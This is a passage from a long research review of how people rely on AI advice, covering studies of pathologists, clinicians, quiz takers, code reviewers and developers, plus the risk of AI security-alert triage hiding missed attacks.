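The finding about expertise is also ambiguous because participants described their own expertise. Those who discounted advice that contradicted them may have had the expertise to justify doing so, or they may have overrated themselves.

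### Pathologists estimating tumour content

Numerical estimates avoid the problem with counting acceptance, because researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with a figure from a real AI model on the screen. The gap was long enough for them to forget their first answers, but it also means that a "matching" figure matched their view from two weeks earlier, and some estimates might have changed even without the AI.

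The main analysis covered final estimates that were more than 5 percentage points off, where the AI and both of the person's estimates erred in the same direction. For each extra point between the AI's figure and the person's first estimate, the final estimate ended up 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. Someone who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's figure would produce the same result. Starting from an estimate of 40%, they would finish 6.1 points short of an AI figure of 50% and 12.2 points short of one of 60%. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that people resist advice that contradicts them.

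In a second analysis, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate and the AI's. When the two were at most 15 points apart, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the person's own had 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Every final estimate in this analysis was wrong, but average confidence was higher when the person's first estimate was close to the AI's, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

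The study's case selection could produce some of the difference in weights. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first estimates 60%, and the AI gives 40%. If the pathologist adopts the AI's figure, the final estimate is right and the case drops out of the analysis. If the pathologist stays near 60%, the case remains and counts as resistance to distant advice.

The selection had the opposite effect when the figures were close. Among these cases, the researchers kept only those where the AI was also wrong, so the analysis included pathologists who followed the AI but excluded those who moved away from it to the correct figure. On the same selected cases, a simpler measure of movement towards the AI, from 0 to 1, showed a smaller difference (0.55 for close figures and 0.49 for distant ones).

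The experiment also tested time pressure. For half the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to strengthen confirmation bias, but the link between a participant's first estimate and their distance from the AI weakened from 0.65 to 0.56. Average movement towards the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 across all the images. The researchers suggest that automation bias became dominant, so that hurried pathologists followed the AI whether or not it matched their own view.

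That is plausible, but the two changes may be the same effect measured twice. If people move a larger share of the way towards the AI's answer on every image, measured reliance on the AI rises and measured bias towards their own opinions falls automatically. The experiment is good evidence that hurried experts rely more on AI, but weak evidence that they become less biased towards their own opinions.

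Time pressure increased confirmation bias overall in the software-testing experiments, where testers had a written specification to follow and no AI. Perhaps people in a hurry rely on whatever guidance is most readily available. If so, an analyst on a busy shift would be more likely to follow the AI's label, even when it contradicts the analyst's first impression.

### When deferring to the AI is the better policy

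Both papers on false confirmation treat it as the main danger, but the physicians in the ear-infection study also lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have made 44 errors instead of 52. They would have corrected the 22 remaining errors from true conflicts but made 14 new ones in false conflicts, where they had rightly kept their own answer.

Someone who sometimes follows the AI when they disagree, but can't tell when it is right, ends up with an accuracy between their own and the AI's. The physicians were right 50% of the time alone and 53% with the AI, which was right 60% of the time. If the AI is more accurate, such a person would do better to follow it every time. A reviewer can improve on a more accurate AI only by recognising some of the cases it gets wrong.

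In Rosenbacke's reanalysis of the melanoma experiment, the least accurate quarter of clinicians improved from 50% to 67% accuracy when they saw the AI's answers. That was still well below the AI's accuracy, so they would have done better by deferring to it more. But the 15 clinicians who had matched or beaten the AI when working alone fell from 87% to 77%.

Rosenbacke concludes that the weakest clinicians should rely on the AI more and the strongest should rely on it less. This is sensible in principle but, as Rosenbacke recognises, hard to apply, because a hospital may not know in advance who is in which group. Each clinician judged only about 14 images, so some of the 15 may have been lucky and not really better than the AI.

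Kokje, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested ways to reduce reliance on AI by delaying its advice or showing it selectively, for example only when it contradicted the person's decision. People followed wrong advice less often, but they also disregarded correct advice more often. If the AI is usually right, the second effect could outweigh the first.

For a security team, the case for deferring to the AI depends on whether its measured accuracy applies to current alerts. Attackers change their methods, and one who learns what the AI mislabels can exploit that error repeatedly. An analyst may also have evidence that the AI lacks, such as a mailbox log. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect the difference in harm between a missed intrusion and a false alarm.

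A team could therefore defer to the AI only when it labels an alert suspicious. Analysts would investigate every such alert, even one that looks harmless to them, but would check the relevant logs before closing an alert that the AI labels harmless. This would take more time than accepting every label, so a busy team might require the log check only for accounts where an intrusion would do serious damage.

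## Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easier to check. If they only make the answers more convincing, people tend to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The evidence comes from clinicians, members of the public answering factual questions, and online workers solving mazes, so any conclusion about code review or alert triage is partly an inference.

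Explanations are supposed to help people catch an AI's mistakes by exposing the faulty reasons behind them. An analyst who sees only the label "harmless" has no reasons to examine, but if the AI adds that the employee is travelling, the analyst can open the calendar and find that the trip ended last week.

Explanations help people catch mistakes only if wrong answers tend to come with weaker reasons. If a language model can argue equally well for "harmless" and "malicious", its argument should not change the analyst's belief. But an analyst who already suspects that a login is harmless gains several arguments for that view, and may accept them without checking. A study by Bauer, Zahn and Hinz, cited in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022), found that people held their beliefs more strongly when an explanation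 supported them, but did not give them up when an explanation contradicted them.

### Faster agreement among clinicians

Wysocki and colleagues looked for signs of the same bias in 23 health professionals, who decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. A tool gave a recommendation and a severity score for each patient. For the last five patients, it also showed how the patient compared with earlier ones and which features had raised or lowered the score.

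When clinicians agreed with the tool, their decisions took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. When they disagreed, their decisions took 84 seconds with the explanation and 61 without it, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that explanations reassured clinicians who already agreed and made the others think for longer.

Decision times are weak evidence of confirmation bias. All participants saw the explanations in the second half, when they had more practice and perhaps less patience. They also made only one decision per patient, with the recommendation already visible, so a quick agreement could equally reflect automation bias or an easy case.

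One result favours explanations. The tool assessed only the severity of COVID-19, and for one patient in each half it wrongly recommended discharge because it did not account for complications of cancer treatment. Eight of the 23 clinicians overrode it when it gave no explanation, and 12 did when it gave one. But these were two different patients, and one may have been easier to get right. Thirteen clinicians said the explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool went wrong, and four said they understood it less.

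### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI answered each question and was wrong half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. They chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so many participants found the wrong answers plausible from the start.

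The last column of the table applies the same rates of agreement to an AI that is right nine times out of ten.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy | Accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
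| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, but participants don't seem to have noticed that those explanations were worse. When no sources were given, they rated Theta's justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer appeared alone, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

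Providing sources increased agreement with Theta's right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Answers took an average of 2.1 minutes when people opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

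Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

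The best format depends on how often the AI is wrong. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, but with an AI that was right 90% of the time, a persuasive explanation would do more good than harm. Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for a security team, though. If accepting one false assurance that code is safe does more harm than doubting many true ones, what matters most is how often people agree with wrong answers. They did so least often when they had sources and no explanation.

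Kim and colleagues did not ask for people's own answers first, so the experiment measured overreliance and not confirmation bias.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task themselves, against what they stand to lose by accepting a wrong answer. A simple version of this account is that a check is worth making when

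c < d × q × L

where c is the effort the check takes, d is the chance that it exposes a mistake if there is one, q is the chance that the AI is wrong, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. Without an explanation, the only available check may be to do the whole task again. An explanation can help by making the check cheaper or more likely to expose a mistake.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and someone would spend ten minutes to avoid a wrong answer. A check that never misses a mistake is worth up to two minutes of their time. If checking means redoing the task, which takes four minutes, the person will accept the AI's answer without checking, but they will check if an explanation cuts the time to 30 seconds.

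Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some versions, the AI also showed its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

| Change | What it does in the formula | Effect on overreliance |
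|---|---|---|
| Path drawn on a small or medium maze | Saves little effort | No detectable change |
| Path drawn on a large maze | Saves a lot of effort | Lower |
| Path written as "left, up, right" and so on | Saves little effort, because people must trace it themselves | No detectable change |
| Drawn path turns blue after crossing a wall | Makes the mistake obvious | None at all among 15 people |
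| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Increases the loss from a wrong answer | Lower |

The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations by offering less pay for mazes that came with one. Participants would give up about 19 more credits, out of 100, for a drawn path than for a written one.

The mazes had clear answers, low stakes and explanations that always revealed the AI's mistakes. Kim and colleagues' quiz questions were closer to ordinary use, and wrong answers usually came with a fluent, consistent explanation that was easy to read but unlikely to reveal the mistake. This difference may be why explanations reduced overreliance in the large mazes but increased it in the quiz.

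People have to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong, and its explanation can distort that estimate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that users can mistake polished writing for a sign of reliability. Users who make this mistake will see less reason to check the AI's work, even though it is wrong just as often.

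Analysts' prior beliefs also affect their estimate of the risk that the AI is wrong. An analyst can reasonably check the AI less often when it agrees with them, if its mistakes are unrelated to their own. But if the AI is only repeating their view and they treat that as independent support, they will underestimate the risk and skip checks they should make. The company also bears most of the loss from a missed mistake, while the analyst does the checking, so a check that is worthwhile for the company may not seem worthwhile to the analyst.

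### A paragraph or a failing test

None of these experiments compared ways of presenting a security finding, so applying the account to security findings is an inference. Suppose a programmer's change puts text from a web form into a database command. One AI reviewer writes a fluent paragraph saying that the code is safe because an earlier function removes dangerous characters. To check this, a person has to find the function, read it, and confirm that all text from the form passes through it. Another AI reviewer provides a test that anyone on the team can run. The test enters an attacker's text into the form and fails because the database returns private records.

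If accepting a wrong finding would waste eight hours of work and each AI is wrong 5% of the time, accepting a finding unchecked wastes 24 minutes on average. Tracing the code might take 40 minutes, so a busy reviewer would accept the paragraph. Running the test takes about a minute, so the reviewer would probably run it. The test result will be the same whether or not the reviewer already believed that the code was safe.

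The comparison isn't quite even, because a failing test can show that code is unsafe but no number of passing tests can prove it safe. An AI that judges code safe could at least include the attacks it tried, so that a reviewer can rerun them and add others. If it chose only attacks it expected the code to resist, its tests would have the same weakness as those of programmers who test only what the specification states. A test can also fail because the AI wrote it badly, so the reviewer has to read the test as well as run it, but that is usually quicker than tracing the code.

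### Which explanations help physicians?

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but overall performance still improved in two of them. This can happen when the AI is usually right, as in the last column of the quiz table.

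*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan.

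Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw five possible diagnoses with a reason for each. Radiologists who saw the five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI, even though physicians often list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

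Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes. But the step-by-step version was also the most accurate. It gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the short version and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list, so some of the benefit may have come from following better advice. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage over working without AI fell to 4.6 points. That adjustment may be too strict, because explanations may help by making physicians think for longer.

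A 2026 study in Nature Medicine found a different pattern in the diagnosis of skin disease. It included nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Explanations improved lay people's accuracy, but MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes this largely to deference. Lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether or not they were correct, and found vague ones more convincing, perhaps partly because vague explanations contain little that anyone could check.

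Clinicians in that study resisted wrong advice better, and they performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, as reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The radiologists instead did best with detailed reasoning, possibly because the step-by-step text named specific findings that they could compare with the scan and the case notes. But the studies differed in many other ways, so neither supports a general rule about how much explanation experts need.

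### Why the explanation may not be the real reason

An explanation can be convincing, and even correct, without describing how the AI reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people) from faithfulness (how closely it reflects the model's actual decision process).

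A language model generates each piece of its answer based on the text so far, so if it gives a verdict first, it can then produce reasons that fit the verdict, whatever led to it. Even writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it reflects how the model reached its verdict. A model can easily justify an answer it did not choose. To create Theta's explanations, Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o which answer to defend, right or wrong, and it wrote a paragraph for each answer.

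An unfaithful explanation can still help a reviewer check the current answer. Suppose an AI labels some code safe mainly because a variable is called "clean_input", but its explanation cites a filter on line 40. The reviewer can test that filter, and if it works, that is good evidence that the code is safe, however the AI reached its answer. But if the reviewer concludes that the AI looks for filters, they may wrongly trust it on another file where the variable has the same name but nothing cleans the input.

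## How does AI output change what developers and code reviewers find?

Developers who start from an AI-written review tend to comment on the code it flags. In the main experiment, they reported more problems than developers who worked alone, but no more of the serious ones. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now very old, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. The evidence covers professional developers and computing students, some of whom worked on security flaws, but not analysts handling alerts.

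### Reviewing code with an AI review on the screen

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 people with an average of 11 years of programming experience. All but one were working as professional developers, and the other was a former one. They reviewed short Java or Python programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs. Some were bugs, such as using base 8 to write a number in hexadecimal, which is base 16. Most only made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it.

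Tufano and colleagues asked each developer to review three programs, one with no AI review, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a complete review that identified every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told developers it was automatic, to simulate a far better AI than existed at the time. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they were given and add their own. The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition.

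| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
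| Confidence in the review, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that the AI reported. The table's figures for GPT-4 give a lower share, 81%, probably because the 89% is an average of the share kept in each review, which counts a long review with many deleted comments the same as any other.

Many of the comments were valid but minor, so keeping most of them isn't in itself a sign of bias. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found by hand averaged 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments praised a method and suggested adding notes to explain it, although the code was already fairly clear. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, including the hexadecimal one.

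The AI reviews did not save time. Reviews took longer on average in both AI conditions, though the differences could be due to chance, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as errors. Even when every AI comment was correct, developers still had to read it and check it against the code. Their confidence hardly changed. The validating chatbots that made people more certain of their political views had told them they were right, but a list of faults in someone else's code doesn't show whether the reviewer has missed any.

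### Did the AI's comments stop people from looking elsewhere?

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who were given these reviews produced final reviews containing 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they kept all the issues GPT-4 had found, they found only about one in seven of those it missed, though this rough estimate mixes an average with a median. Finding half of the missed issues would have raised their total to 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's review first biased developers' search.

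Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 mostly caught easy-to-spot issues that developers would have found anyway. If so, the combined total would be close to 50% even if developers searched as hard as ever. The researchers could test this by checking how often people working without GPT-4 found the issues it missed.

The result is also imprecise. GPT-4's review had almost no estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. If the chance of finding an issue was 50% without GPT-4's review, it could be anywhere from 33% to 66% with it.

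The lines that developers commented on are better evidence that the AI directed their attention. Developers covered about as many lines with an AI review as without one, but their reviews overlapped more when they had one. In one Java program, three developers without an AI review raised eight issues in places that neither of the others mentioned, while three developers with GPT-4's review raised only three.

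Some of this overlap is automatic, since people who keep the same AI comments will comment on the same lines. Developers who had the complete review added 5.6 issues of their own to the four planted ones, while those working alone found about two of the planted issues and 5.7 others. The similar numbers of additional issues suggest that developers with the complete review may not have searched much less than those working alone.

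Overlap between reviewers' findings matters most when a team relies on several reviewers. A second review is useful because two people who search independently are likely to notice different things. If both start from the same AI review, the second person may add little, even if each review looks thorough on its own.

### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Tufano and colleagues did not measure confirmation bias. They showed developers the AI's review without first asking what they thought of the code, so the study has no record of earlier beliefs that the review could have confirmed. The review also listed faults, which was unlikely to reassure a developer who hoped the code was sound.

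Concentrating on flagged lines looks more like anchoring. It could also be automation bias, if developers assumed lines without comments were fine. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell some developers that the same comments came from a colleague. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing review comments helped 85 people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. So comments can direct a reviewer's attention without any AI involved, which can be useful if they point to the right kind of problem.

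Confirmation bias could still enter later. Suppose GPT-4 comments that a program is slow, and the developer concludes that speed is its main weakness. The developer may then look for more slow code and interpret an odd calculation as a clumsy shortcut rather than a bug. The experiment recorded which lines people commented on but not what they were thinking, so its records can't show whether this happened.

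### Would a stronger AI reviewer change the result?

Newer AI reviewers find more bugs than earlier ones. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on past changes to real software that had introduced known bugs. The best system, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. The reviewers did considerably worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project.

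*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with the best systems catching about a third of known defects. The two benchmarks used different bugs and scoring methods, and *CR-Bench-v2* included older models such as GPT-5.2. Neither involved human reviewers, so neither measured what people find after reading the AI's comments.

A better AI could reduce the overall harm from biased attention. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds half of the bugs and the AI finds 72%. If the reviewer keeps the AI's findings and catches one in seven of the bugs it missed, together they find 76%. That is far more than the reviewer finds alone, but less than the 86% they would find if the reviewer caught half of the bugs the AI missed. The narrower search could cancel out GPT-4's help, but it would only reduce the benefit of an AI this good. The remaining bugs, though, would be ones that neither the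 AI nor a reviewer guided by it tends to notice.

Developers may also trust AI comments less in everyday work than they did in the experiment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. The 16.6% isn't directly comparable to the 89% that Tufano's developers kept, because leaving a comment in a review takes no effort, while adopting a suggestion means changing the software. Developers may also decide that a valid suggestion isn't worth the work. The low rate suggests that developers don't accept AI suggestions indiscriminately, but it doesn't show whether reviewers overlooked code that the agents didn't comment on.

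Developers still complain about long AI reviews. In the experiment, final reviews based on GPT-4's comments averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for those written from scratch. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 53% reported AI comments that were too wordy or complex, and 39% reported too many comments. Reviewers who spend time on these comments have less left for the rest of the code, which could narrow their search even without any bias.

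The evidence lacks an experiment that gives human reviewers comments from a current AI and counts the problems they find in code the AI didn't flag. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled and field studies of automation bias among people reviewing AI-generated changes as future work.

### Watching developers work with language models

A different approach is to watch people at work and identify biased decisions as they happen. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals for an hour each. Participants chose their own projects and language models, and said what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or sending a prompt, and marked any that seemed to involve one of 15 categories of bias.

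They coded 983 of the 2,013 actions (48.8%) as biased. Of the 808 actions that involved a language model, 456 (56.4%) were coded as biased, compared with 527 (43.7%) of the other 1,205. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved a language model. That share was 46.4%.

The category closest to confirmation bias was belief confirmation, in which someone chose an option or interpreted information according to what they already believed. It applied to 77 of the language-model actions, about one in ten, and to eight of the 14 participants. In one case, ChatGPT gave a participant a faulty answer to a debugging question. When it later gave the correct answer, the participant dismissed it as "just providing the same thing again" because they already believed ChatGPT couldn't help.

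Zhou and colleagues found other biases more often than confirmation bias. They coded 156 developer actions involving a language model as instant gratification, such as pasting in code without checking it because it might work straight away. In another 102, developers favored a suggestion because it came from an automated source, a category that includes automation bias. Developers in these sessions seemed to accept code more often out of haste or deference than because it matched their beliefs.

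These counts depend heavily on the researchers' interpretation. Another of the 77 actions was a participant's decision to accept ChatGPT's suggestion of Chart.js, a charting tool the participant already had in mind and believed was popular. That may have been a sensible choice. As with Wason's students, the same action can result from bias or good judgement, and thinking aloud only partly reveals which. The researchers resolved disagreements by discussion and could see when a participant was using a language model, so their expectations may have influenced how they classified the actions.

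Some bias categories also fit work with language models better than other work. Thanking a chatbot, for example, could count as treating a tool as human. This can't explain the whole difference, because a set of categories designed before developers used these models gave a similar gap, 53.7% to 42.7%. But developers may turn to a language model when they are stuck or in a hurry, and they might have made just as many biased decisions then without it. The statistical test also treated the actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people and one mistake often led to several more.

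Coding actions as biased also did little to identify decisions that went wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that participants later undid, redid or discarded 30% of the language-model actions coded as biased and 29% of the others. The rate for actions coded as belief confirmation was 34%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Undoing an action is an incomplete measure of harm, since a bug may not appear until long after an hour's session. Still, the study is better evidence of how such biases might look in practice than of how often they cause damage.

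### When reviewers think an AI wrote the code

Reviewers may judge code differently if they know that an AI wrote it. To test this separately from the quality of the code, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) showed 32 software practitioners four short Python files and tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed, and the researchers had added some faults. They labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

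Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. For one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference for very short passages. If people simply trusted AI-written code, they would probably spend less time on it.

The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points on the screen. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and longer ones suggest scanning. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion is debatable, because someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it, and the paper cites earlier research that linked longer looks at faulty code to finding more bugs. The experiment did not measure how many faults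 participants found, so it doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review, either to understand the code or to check the code against it. Some of the extra time may have come from this comparison, so a plain label might have a smaller effect. Relying on the prompt carries a risk similar to relying on a specification when choosing tests, because code can match the prompt exactly and still be insecure if the prompt leaves out security.

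The interviews come closest to showing biased search. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, but 12 said they looked for different problems in labelled passages. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. A reviewer who expects only untidy code and looks only for that will probably find some, and is unlikely to notice if the logic is wrong.

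Using experience to direct a search can also be efficient. If an AI tool makes mostly stylistic mistakes, it makes sense to look for those first. But even a reviewer with good reason to trust the AI's logic should check the code that controls access, for the same reason that a security team should re-check some closed alerts.

### When a patch comes from a "security tool"

Another label had the opposite effect, making people more willing to accept bad code. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave 72 master's students seven real security flaws and several patches for each, produced by automated repair tools. All the patches passed the available tests, but many either left the flaw in place or broke the program in some other way. The students judged each patch and chose one for each flaw. The researchers then told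 them that a tool specialising in security had produced certain patches, and let them change their choices. This was true for one group, but the patches shown to the other group came from a general-purpose tool.

After hearing this, students chose significantly more of the patches with the security label, whether or not they were correct. Students who received true information switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times, and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven flaws. Students also switched to patches with the false label, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it had the same effect as the true one.

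Papotti and colleagues attribute the switching to authority bias, a tendency to defer to a source because of its status. It also resembles automation bias. Many students abandoned an answer they had already committed to, with no new evidence about the code, which counts against the idea that people simply defend their first judgement. Others never switched, and the experiment did not measure whether the label made students more confident when it supported the patch they had already chosen.

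The students had some reason to defer, since most had no experience of finding security flaws and could reasonably expect a specialist tool to do better than a novice. They may also have thought they were supposed to switch, because the researchers taught the course and revealed the information only after the students had chosen. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its choices without a label, so some switches might have happened anyway. Experienced security engineers would probably rely less on the label, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

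The two label experiments are compatible. Describing code as AI-written may warn reviewers of possible mistakes, while describing a patch as coming from a security tool suggests expertise. The experiments also measured different behaviour, and a reviewer could spend longer on a patch and still accept it. The second experiment is more worrying for a team that uses an AI security product, because the product's name and marketing may suggest expertise it lacks for the particular flaw.

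### Do AI assistants make developers overconfident about security?

An early experiment suggested that people write less secure code when they have an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text and adding a user's details to a database. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without one. Those with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

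Other results from that period were less alarming. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Sandoval and colleagues found that people writing C code with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes the research as fragmented, with results that vary by study design. It cites one randomised trial in which assistants slightly improved how well novices' programs worked without making them less secure.

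A new experiment may help resolve the conflict. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan to have 60 freelance developers repair security flaws with and without a language model. Participants can run visible tests as often as they like, but the researchers will also run hidden tests that try other ways of exploiting each flaw. The hidden tests should detect what the researchers call a fake fix, a patch that passes the functional tests but leaves the program insecure. A developer who relied only on the visible tests could mistake such a patch for a real repair.

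Biolo and colleagues expected participants to produce more fake fixes with a language model than without one. In their pilot with eight PhD students, participants instead produced two fake fixes when working alone and none with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. Eight of 16 patches passed all the security tests with the model's help, compared with seven of 16 without it, which is too small a difference to be evidence either way.

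Perry's finding about confidence also differs from that of Tufano and colleagues, whose reviewers were about equally confident with and without AI. The difference may come from the tasks. An assistant that writes code gives the developer a finished answer, which can look more expert than the developer's own work, while an AI review lists problems and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. An AI verdict that a change is safe to approve is more like a finished answer, so it might raise a reviewer's confidence more than a list of problems does, but neither experiment tested such a verdict.

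## What happens when AI sorts security alerts before analysts see them?

When an AI closes a security alert as harmless, usually nobody collects the evidence that could prove it wrong. The team then records few missed attacks, however many there were. Security teams still have good reason to automate, because they get far more alerts than people can investigate. The evidence on this comes from security work, but few controlled experiments have involved practising analysts.

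### How a missed attack enters the records as harmless

Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts in a month, and 20 of them come from real attacks. An AI closes 9,000 alerts as harmless, including 4 of the 20 real ones, and analysts investigate the other 1,000. Even if they recognise all 16 attacks in their queue, the company has missed a fifth of the attacks. It will record 16 attacks and 16 detections, because nobody opened the other 4 alerts.

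These are errors of omission, and they can also distort the AI's training. If the company trains the next version on past decisions, the four attacks enter the data as examples of harmless activity. If it also tests against those records, a new version that correctly flags the four alerts will appear to have raised four false alarms, while one that closes them will be scored as correct.

The result resembles confirmation bias, even if nobody holds a belief. The first label determines which evidence people collect, and only that evidence can contradict the label. Because nobody checks the closed alerts, the company runs only positive tests, in Klayman and Ha's terms.

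Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, describe a system at the Chinese internet company Baidu that learns from analysts' past decisions to dismiss alerts or escalate them (pass them on for investigation). It writes its own triage rules and uses them only if they escalate every alert that analysts had escalated in a sample of 100. This check guards against missing what the analysts caught, but the rules can still repeat the analysts' mistakes. On later alerts, the rules matched every escalation in three of four categories, but only 80.7% in the fourth. One of the later test sets contained only five escalated alerts, so even a perfect score on it would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

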